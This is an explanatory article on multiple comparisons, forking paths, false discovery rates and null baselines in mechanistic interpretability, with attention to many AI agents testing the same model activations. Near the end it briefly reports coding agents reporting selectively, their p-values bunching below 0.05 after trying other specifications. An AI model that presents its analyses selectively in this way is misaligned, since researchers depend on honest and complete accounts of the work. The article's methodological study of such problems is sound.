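# Multiple comparisons and forking paths when many agents search a language model's internals

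## How claims about a language model's internals are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes. Most of the work now concerns language models, networks that take in text and output a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). A typical claim is that some part of the model does a particular job, such as tracking whether a film review is positive, or that a small group of parts together picks the name that completes a sentence. The evidence comes from experiments on a limited set of prompts (the texts given to the model), so a pattern can appear by chance. A single model has tens of thousands of parts that could be tested. AI systems now run many of these tests themselves, so interpretability researchers regularly face the old statistical question of how far to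 trust a finding selected from a great many.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model processes text in layers. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer takes that list as input and adds its output to it. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in experiments, the list has 512 entries. Numbers that a model computes internally while processing a prompt, such as these, are called activations. They change from prompt to prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, for instance from an adjective to the end of the sentence, while neurons work on each token separately.

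The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes single neurons as poor units of interpretation because one neuron is often active in several unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large set, and a penalty during training keeps most patterns inactive for any given token. Each pattern, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations.

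Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used an autoencoder that breaks down the activations at layer 3 of Pythia-70M into 32,768 features. The prompts were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Feature 26371 was active on only about 5% of the sentences, but among the features Enkhbayar examined, it ranked third in how much it helped predict the label, so it looks like a sentiment feature.

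A component is any internal part of a model that a claim can be about, such as a feature, neuron, attention head or direction. A circuit is a small set of components that researchers say carry out a task together. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Their prompts praise or criticize a film and end with "This movie is", which the model completes. Nine attention heads carry out most of this task. Some move information about sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the later word "movie". Others move it from all three words to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

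### Association tests and intervention tests

In an association test, researchers run many labelled prompts through the model, record a component's activation on each, and check whether the activation correlates with the label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, put the activations in a table with one row per prompt and one column per feature. For each feature, they rank the prompts by activation and compare the ranks of one group of prompts with those of the rest. A common variant is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict the label from the activations. Its accuracy shows how much information about the label the activations carry.

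An association between a feature and some property of the text doesn't show that the model uses that feature. If positive reviews happen to contain more exclamation marks, a feature for exclamation marks will also be associated with positive sentiment. So researchers also change a component's activation and see whether the output changes. They can remove the activation (ablation), add more of a direction (steering), or copy in the value from another prompt (activation patching). Tigges and colleagues patched activations between pairs such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". They stored the activations from one sentence, then ran the model repeatedly on the other, each time swapping in the stored activation of a single component. The further a swap moves the output towards the first sentence's answer, the more that component matters for the task. In an ablation experiment,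 removing the sentiment direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews by 76%.

An intervention needs a control because almost any damage to the activations can hurt the output. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets a chosen group of features to zero, then does the same to a random group of equal size, and tests whether the chosen group has the larger effect. But removing one group can still change the activations more than removing another of equal size. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the part of the activations that lies along eight emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy at classifying tweets fell by 9.33 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger, against less than one point for a random set of directions of the same dimension. Removing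 the emotion directions also changed the activations much more. In the smaller model, it changed 4.66% of their squared size, against 0.77% for the random set. When the researchers scaled the removal down so that both changes were equally large, the extra loss compared with the random set shrank to 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger.

Probes on the same emotion directions had predicted the sentiment of tweets with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy, but intervening on those directions had only a modest effect. The matched figures show how much the measured effect depends on the choice of control. The models may still rely substantially on these directions, since matching left much of the emotion component in place.

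Correlational and steering tests sometimes agree. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Activation along a "blissful" direction had a correlation of 0.71 with an activity's score, and steering with that direction raised scores by 212 points on average. Across 35 emotion directions, the strength of the correlation between activation and score predicted the size of the steering effect, with a correlation of 0.85.

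What researchers measure after an intervention also matters. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), deleting a sentiment-related direction from three models lowered the accuracy of a classifier attached to the activations, while deleting a random direction did not. This is evidence about what the activations contain after the deletion, and only indirect evidence about the models' own answers.

### What a single test can tell

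A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that the claimed effect is absent. For feature 26371, the null hypothesis is that its activation is unrelated to the sentiment label. For an ablation, the null hypothesis might be that removing the component hurts the output no more than removing a random one.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test are true. Researchers can estimate it by shuffling the labels among the sentences 10,000 times and recomputing the difference in activation after each shuffle. If 200 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real labels did, the p-value is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result significant and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, this threshold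 gives a 5% chance of a false positive.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean that a feature has a 2% chance of being noise. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out that the calculation also assumes nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. This assumption matters a good deal for interpretability.

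Tests also miss real effects. Statistical power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size exists, and it grows with the effect and with the number of prompts. Greenland and colleagues calculate that at 80% power, a common design target, two studies of the same real effect will both reach significance only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and only one will in 32% of cases. With enough prompts, even a trivial effect gives a tiny p-value, as the American Statistical Association points out in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). Prompts are easy to produce, so this happens often, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando require a minimum effect size as well as significance.

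### One searcher and 32,768 features

Suppose a researcher tests every feature in Enkhbayar's autoencoder against some label at the 0.05 level, and none of the features is related to the label. On average, 32,768 × 0.05, or about 1,638 features, will pass. This average holds whether or not the tests are independent. But features that tend to be active on the same sentences will pass or fail together, so the count in any one search can be well above or below the average.

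The chance of at least one false positive rises quickly with the number of tests. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a test of a true null hypothesis has a 0.95 chance of avoiding a false positive. If all $m$ null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is $0.95^m$, so the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^m$.

| Independent tests, no real effects | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected false positives |
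|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 32,768 | practically 100% | 1,638 |

The formula is not exact when the tests depend on each other. The probability then lies between 5% and $m$ times 5% (or 100%, if that is lower), according to the statistics notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024).

Statisticians summarise false positives in two ways, both defined over a family of tests, meaning whatever set of tests the researcher decides to judge together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed an alternative, the false discovery rate (FDR). If the researcher rejects $R$ null hypotheses and $V$ of those rejections are mistaken, the FDR is the expected value of $V/R$, with the ratio set to zero when $R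 = 0$. When every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is mistaken, so $V/R$ equals 1 whenever there is a rejection, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. When some effects are real, the FDR is equal or lower, often much lower.

The 0.05 threshold is a poor guide to the FDR, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 300 of the 32,768 features really track the label, and the test has 80% power to detect them. The test finds 240 of the 300, but it also passes 5% of the other 32,468, which is about 1,623 features. About 87% of the "discoveries" are therefore false, even though each feature that doesn't track the label had only a 5% chance of passing.

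Which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when a single error would invalidate the overall conclusion, as it would for a claim that all nine heads in a circuit are essential. They recommend controlling the FDR for screening, which produces a list of candidates for further study. Enkhbayar screened the 512 most active features this way and kept 129 at a target FDR of 0.1. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can then report that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives, but controlling the FDR limits only the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions of the procedure, so the share in any one list can be higher. Every procedure for keeping either rate below a chosen level requires researchers to specify which tests belong to the family.

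### Many tests, or one test chosen after a look

The problem of multiple comparisons arises when a researcher runs many tests and picks out the significant ones. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, described a related problem that can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. They write a test as $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude, which measure to use and which comparison to make. With preregistration, the researcher settles $\phi$ before the data arrive. In "fishing", the researcher computes many versions of the test and reports the best. The related problem is the case in between, $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the researcher runs a single test but its details depend on the data, so different data would have led to a different test.

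"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the example of a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths test depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. A researcher who sees the pattern among men and tests only men has run just one test and has not searched through several for a significant result.

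A researcher has the same freedom with the sentiment feature. Suppose the researcher looks at the activations, notices that the feature separates positive from negative reviews at the last token, and tests it there, reasoning that only the last token comes after the whole sentence. If the separation had instead appeared in the average over all tokens, the researcher could have justified testing the average equally well, because averages are less noisy. If the two versions were independent and the researcher always took the more promising one, the false-positive rate would be nearly 10% instead of 5%, even though the researcher computed only one p-value. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) therefore counts the paths not taken as additional tests. In practice nobody has a list of these paths, so the number of tests $m$ in the formula $1 - 0.95^m$ is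 unknown.

Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value depends partly on analyses the researcher never ran. A p-value describes what would happen in data that nobody observed, so calculating it requires accounting for how the researcher would have analyzed those data. They accept that it is paradoxical, and it may seem unfair, to fault researchers for analyses they never ran.

Both problems do less damage when the effect is large. Tigges and colleagues tried their sentiment directions at every layer of a model and reported the best layer, which is a choice among many tests. But their strongest direction reversed the model's verdict on 53.5% of pairs of review phrases, while a random direction reversed 0.6%, and picking the best layer cannot account for a gap that wide. Khan and colleagues made eight comparisons, with much smaller effects. In one, on film reviews, the 95% confidence interval (the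 range of effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject) was 0.12 to 1.09 points, which excludes zero, but the p-value after adjustment for all eight comparisons was 0.11. Their tweet results remained significant after the adjustment, but they call those results exploratory because they had inspected that sample before the final comparison. Adjusting for eight tests does not correct for choices that the earlier inspection may have influenced.

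### Many agents, one set of activations

The calculations above assume a single searcher who knows everything that was tried. The work is now spreading to agents, AI systems that plan, run and report experiments on their own. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent that investigates a model's components one at a time with a simpler automated interpretability system, in which a language model gets a fixed batch of results and describes each component in a single pass. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, one agent searches for features and another proposes explanations and tests them, typically on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not. The two agents share a workspace and a memory, and one evaluation covered 1,600 features. Separate teams also share data. Tigges and colleagues, Enkhbayar, Khan and colleagues and *Nine Emotion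 Centroids* all used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection of film-review sentences from which SST-2 derives. Once someone has stored a model's activations on such a dataset, another association test takes almost no compute, and any number of agents can run their own. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system logs its own prompts and results, but the total number of tests on a shared dataset is known only if all the agents that use it pool their logs.

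## What makes a reported mechanism a false discovery

Researchers could count the agents' tests from pooled logs, but to estimate what share of the reported findings is false, they also need to define "false". The meaning of the false discovery rate depends on the null hypothesis used in each test. For example, researchers might claim that the sentiment feature in Pythia-70M has an activation associated with the label, that training created this association, or that the model uses the feature to judge reviews. Each claim has its own null hypothesis. Enkhbayar's screen compared features with knockoffs (synthetic copies that carry no extra information about the label), so its error rate applies only to the first claim.

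### Patterns that also appear in a random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found voxels, small volumes of the scanned brain, whose signal predicted the emotional situations. It found them because it ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. *Dead Salmons of Interpretability*, an interactive notebook by Hartman, simulates the mistake with thousands of voxels that contain only noise, and about 5% of them pass at p < 0.05.

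*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment on a language model. It replaces the salmon with BERT, an early Google model, using random rather than trained weights, so the model has learned nothing about sentiment. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they found the directions along which these averages vary most (the principal components) and tested whether each correlated with the sentiment label. Some correlated with it at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

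The correlations and the probe need different remedies. The correlations were individually weak, and the researchers expect a standard correction for multiple comparisons to remove them. The probe's accuracy is probably real, but it doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence but leave traces of them in the activations, and words like "awful" predict the label. For this reason *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the uncorrected correlations as the easy case. The hard cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

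The paper distinguishes four failure modes:

- Estimation error: results vary with the sample, the random seed or the settings. The false positives of uncorrected testing belong here.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, as when a researcher looks for one responsible feature and the model spreads the work over fifty.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
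- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher reports, say, that a probe can read sentiment as evidence that the network computes it.

Correcting for multiple comparisons helps only with estimation error, and only with part of it. Comparing with random networks addresses much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem because more precise estimates do not resolve it.

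Appendix A of the paper turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then draws new random weights $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis on each random copy, and counts the copies that score at least as high:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

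If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The false-positive guarantee holds for any number of copies $B$, but a small $B$ limits how low the p-value can go. A Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 32,768 features, a researcher would need at least 655,359 random copies for any feature to pass. A single feature also has no obvious counterpart in a random copy. The test therefore suits a claim about a layer or a circuit better than a screen of individual features.

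The researchers tried it on probes, with 100 random networks per task. On 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, though the later layers showed an upward trend. A probe trained on so few sentences may miss a modest gain, so this result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer.

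Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether marks in a text fell on the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, and scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced every token's usual embedding with fresh noise. In the smallest model, random weights scored lower than trained ones.

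In random networks, most features responded to one token or a few at every depth, whereas in trained networks the features of later layers were less tied to particular tokens. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain and can exist without training. It can therefore be true that a feature in a random network detects a word, but false that the network has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that autoencoders find more than random networks contain, not that they never do.

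*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. On Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour through features. But not all of the baselines were purely random. One let each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The feature could therefore still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The paper's test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. It used activations built from 3,200 known features, and three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting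 for about 71% of the variance.

Random weights are only one possible null. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares language models with recordings of brain activity, and uses random weights to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. Shuffling labels takes less compute, but the test can be much too easy. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, where any smooth quantity passes a shuffling test because shuffling destroys the smoothness. It therefore requires a score above the 95th percentile of scores from a set of untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), however, shuffling gave the stricter test of an intervention, because a direction fitted to shuffled labels was harder to beat than a random direction with the typical geometry of the activations. A null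 is most informative when it goes through the same fitting and selection as the claim, and keeps every structure except the one the claim is about.

### A correlate with no causal role

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that distinguish a model's failures from its successes. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They recorded 24,576 autoencoder features at layer 8 for each prompt, then compared each feature's average activation on the failed and successful prompts. After the Holm correction, which controls the family-wise error rate, 146 features remained significant.

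Feature 17,491 was the strongest, with a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. The difference was 2.93 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. An automatic label described the feature as responding to cryptographic keys. The prompts used eight objects, including "the keys", and the feature barely activated on the other seven. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). These results suggested a plausible mechanism in which the word "keys" activates a concept from cryptography, which then disrupts the choice of name.

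If this feature alone caused the failures, removing it should restore accuracy. Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted its contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts, and accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The feature may only register the word "keys" while something else causes the failures. It may also cause them together with other features, or the damage may happen before layer 8. The researchers leave these possibilities open and rule out only the simplest explanation, that this feature alone causes the failures at this layer.

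No correction for multiple comparisons would have caught this, because the association is real and extremely strong in these prompts. If the error rate is defined for associations, feature 17,491 is correctly counted as a true discovery. It becomes a false discovery when a report claims that it causes the failures. The feature isn't special as a predictor either. A classifier on the raw activations separated failures from successes about as well as one that used the 100 best features (0.929 against 0.927, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

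### Real effects too small to matter

For a given set of weights and distribution of prompts, the average effect of removing a component is a fixed number, which researchers can measure as precisely as they like by adding prompts. It is almost never exactly zero, because components share the residual stream and removing one usually changes later computations at least slightly. Associations are also almost never exactly zero, because natural text is full of weak correlations.

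Suppose a feature's mean activation differs by $d = 0.01$ standard deviations between positive and negative reviews. The two distributions overlap by more than 99%. With $n$ independent reviews of each kind, the expected test statistic is about $z = d\sqrt{n/2}$, and a result is significant at the 0.05 level when $z$ exceeds 1.96.

| Prompts of each kind | Expected z | p-value at that z |
|---|---|---|
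| 100 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 2.24 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.07 | about 0.0000000000015 |

With a million prompts, this useless feature would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for all 32,768 features. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) wouldn't exclude it either. If nearly every null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is false, hardly any rejections are mistaken, so a long list of trivial findings can have an FDR close to zero.

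One remedy is to test against a minimum effect size. The null hypothesis is then that the effect is no larger than some value $\delta_{\min}$, and the researcher rejects it only when the whole confidence interval is above that value. Adding prompts then makes a trivial effect less likely to pass, because the interval narrows around a value below $\delta_{\min}$. Khan and colleagues' result for film reviews would fail this test with $\delta_{\min}$ set to half a percentage point, because its interval began at 0.12 percentage points.

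Choosing $\delta_{\min}$ takes judgement, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds of this kind because a claim that misses one has clearly failed, and nobody can quietly restate it as something weaker. The threshold also has to be in the units of the claim, so a claim about causes needs a minimum change in the output. In GPT-2, 105 features differed between failures and successes by more than 0.8 standard deviations, but removing the strongest of them did not restore accuracy.

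Comparison with random networks works differently because scores vary from one set of random weights to another, and adding prompts doesn't remove this variation. The trained network has to stand out from it. If the variation is small, though, a tiny advantage can still look overwhelming. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with Pythia-160M, where probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after random layers the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers improved only slightly on the random ones, but by the end of the model the gap was about 25 times the random networks' spread (a Z-score of 25). Training clearly added something, but the Z-score doesn't measure how much, so a comparison with random networks also needs a minimum effect size.

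### Incompatible circuits that pass the same tests

For circuits, an early attempt to define failure came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone should do the task about as well as the full model.
- Independence: the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
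- Minimality: no connection in the circuit should be superfluous.

Shi and colleagues' equivalence test had a tolerance of 0.1, so a circuit could outscore the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts and still count as equivalent. This was an early use of a minimum effect size. But the test's null hypothesis is that the circuit is equivalent, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject that hypothesis, and testing on too few prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

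Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand behaved as the tests predict. Of four circuits from the literature, one for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, for the kind of sentence that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, and a circuit for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt passed none of the three tests. About 20% of the connections in the name circuit and 50% in the year circuit could be removed with little loss. Yet both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections. These results support the claim that each circuit has something to do with its task, but not the claim that it is exactly the circuit for that task.

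Even when a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly, other explanations may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to read the neurons of each of these circuits as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network whose activations responded to interventions as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

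Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. In their toy networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits, so it is unknown whether language models have as many incompatible explanations.

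*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of how rival explanations arise. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone leaves the output equal to $X$. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the model's output perfectly, so testing more prompts cannot distinguish them. Preferring smaller circuits rules out $\{A, B\}$, which is the full mechanism, and leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied.

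A richer intervention separates them. If $A$ is set to 1 while $X$ is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ predicts 0 because it leaves out $A$. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A, B\}$. In this example the researchers knew which interventions to try. Finding them in a large network, where backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, is an open problem. Until that is solved, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of an arbitrary one.

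### Claims true only of the prompts tested

The GPT-2 study also shows how much a finding can depend on the choice of prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated their analysis on five random samples of 300 prompts. GPT-2 small did badly in every sample when the object was the keys, with failure rates between 75.0% and 93.3%. But feature 17,491 was the strongest marker of failure in only one of the five. In the original sample, the next nine features were almost as strong, at 2.66 to 2.90 standard deviations, so small changes in the prompts could easily change the ranking.

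All five samples used the same eight objects, though, and the model's overall accuracy depends on their proportions. It was 79.7% in a sample where 15% of the prompts happened to mention keys. At that sample's failure rates, accuracy would be about 93% with no keys and about 50% with keys in half the prompts. Each figure is correct for its own mix of objects, but agreement on new prompts from the same generator would not reveal this dependence.

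Whether a mechanism that holds only under some conditions counts as a false discovery depends on how broadly the report claims it holds. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a network modelled on the fly's visual system, found that the circuits that met its criterion varied between trained copies of the network and with how the researcher represented the circuit. It recommends that a claim name the model family, intervention, representation and trained copy for which it holds. For language models, the claim should also name the distribution of prompts.

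### One true mechanism, or an explanation that works

Some disagreements about false discoveries are about what an explanation is for. On the realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm and the researcher's task is to find it. A claim is false if the network does something else, however well the claim predicts the output. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is a simplified model of the network, and it is good if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it.

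*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explains why the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It proposes judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. If the goal is understanding, the task can be a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team had learned little from lower reconstruction error about what autoencoders were good for.

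| Finding | Realist view | Pragmatic view |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern also present in random networks | False if the claim is that training created it | Acceptable if it predicts, though the trained weights add nothing |
| A correlate with no causal role | False as a mechanism | Useful for predicting failures, false as a way to fix them |
| A tiny but real effect | True | Of no use for prediction or control |
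| Incompatible circuits that pass every test | At most one can be true | All acceptable until a task or intervention separates them |
| A claim true only of the tested prompts | False if stated generally | Fails when someone relies on it elsewhere |

The error rate can depend heavily on what counts as a false discovery. If at most one of the 85 perfect XOR circuits is the true mechanism, a list of all 85 contains at least 84 false discoveries, or about 99%. For a pragmatist who only wants to reproduce the network's output, the same list contains none. Adjusting p-values cannot resolve this difference in definition.

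*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability methods against baselines that ignore a model's internals means keeping any method that beats them, whether or not it produced understanding. This worry is fair for benchmarks that reward only performance, but it applies less to tests of predictions about the model's internals, which the DeepMind team also counts as proxy tasks. Both views still need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, and that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries without a null to compare against.

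When many agents search the same activations, a shared log of p-values is not enough to calculate a meaningful error rate, because one agent may have tested for any association and another for a causal effect of at least two percentage points. The log also has to record each test's null hypothesis, its minimum effect size and the prompts it is meant to cover.

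## When more agents mean a larger share of false claims

If every test in a shared log states its null hypothesis, researchers can estimate what share of the reported discoveries is false and whether adding agents raises it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that data-analysis agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. That warning is about the number of claims, not the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the share of claims that are false. Adding agents raises the FDR only if false claims increase by a larger proportion than true ones.

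The argument that parallel search has this effect rests on four premises:

- Each agent tests null hypotheses that no other agent has tested.
- Each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of producing a false claim.
- New agents find few real effects that the others have not already found.
- Agents report the tests that passed and leave out the rest.

The 5% premise is the safest because it follows from the threshold whenever the test is valid. The other premises depend on what the agents do.

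### Forty real effects and a hundred agents

Suppose a layer has 40 real effects, such as features that track some property of the text. All the agents use the same activations, and each tests these 40 effects plus 160 that don't exist, with a different 160 for each agent. They test at the 0.05 level with 80% power. On average, one agent reports 40 × 0.8 = 32 true claims and 160 × 0.05 = 8 false ones, so 20% of its claims are false.

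A second agent adds 8 more false claims but no true ones. It runs the same 40 tests on the same activations, so it finds the same 32 effects and misses the same 8. After merging duplicates, the list looks like this:

| Agents | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 10 | 32 | 80 | 71% |
| 100 | 32 | 800 | 96% |

Giving each agent fresh prompts would barely help. Ten agents would then find nearly all 40 effects, but they would also make 80 false claims, so 67% of the list would still be false.

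The share of false claims rises because the agents run out of real effects to find. If every agent instead had its own layer, with 40 real effects and 160 true null hypotheses, ten agents would report 320 true claims and 80 false ones, and a hundred would report 3,200 and 800. The number of false claims would grow just as fast as before, but their share would stay at 20%.

The share of false claims can also grow when real effects become rarer without running out, as may happen if agents, like people, test their most promising ideas first. Suppose the first 200 hypotheses include 40 real effects, the next 200 include 10 and the next 200 only 2. The merged list is 20% false after the first batch, 30% after the second and 40% after the third. Of the claims from the third batch alone, 86% are false. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) similarly concludes that findings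 in any scientific field are less likely to be true the more relationships the field tests and the less it selects them beforehand.

### Overlapping hypotheses and missing failures

The number of null hypotheses each agent adds depends on how different the agents are. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked language models for new hypotheses to extend published papers. For papers on materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas with five agent frameworks and five language models, and found them more concentrated than human-written papers in the same research areas. But in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026)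 found that reasoning models proposed hypotheses about as diverse as those of human authors, while other models converged on similar ones.

When agents share data, the number of false claims grows more slowly if they test some of the same hypotheses. As a rough illustration, if only 36% of the ten agents' 1,600 null hypotheses were distinct, the agents would make about 29 false claims instead of 80, and 47% of the claims on the list would be false instead of 71%.

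These studies are about research ideas, but a screen of a model's internals needs very few ideas. An agent that tests all 32,768 features of an autoencoder against a new label can add as many as 32,768 new null hypotheses at once. Two agents with the same hypothesis can also analyse it differently, which gives a false claim another chance to pass.

Some evidence suggests that agents report selectively. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had coding agents repeat an empirical analysis with employment as an outcome. The p-values reported across the runs bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had tried specifications other than the original one. In one run, however, Claude declined to lead with its most significant result, saying that the lowest of roughly 30 p-values would make the effect seem better supported than it was. How selective the agents were depended on the model and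 the context, and they also made some choices because those choices seemed sensible.

Bao and colleagues found a bias that comes earlier, in the choice of what to predict. Human authors predicted that an expected effect would be absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every language model did so even less often. This suggests that agents mostly set out to find effects, though it doesn't show that they hide failed tests.

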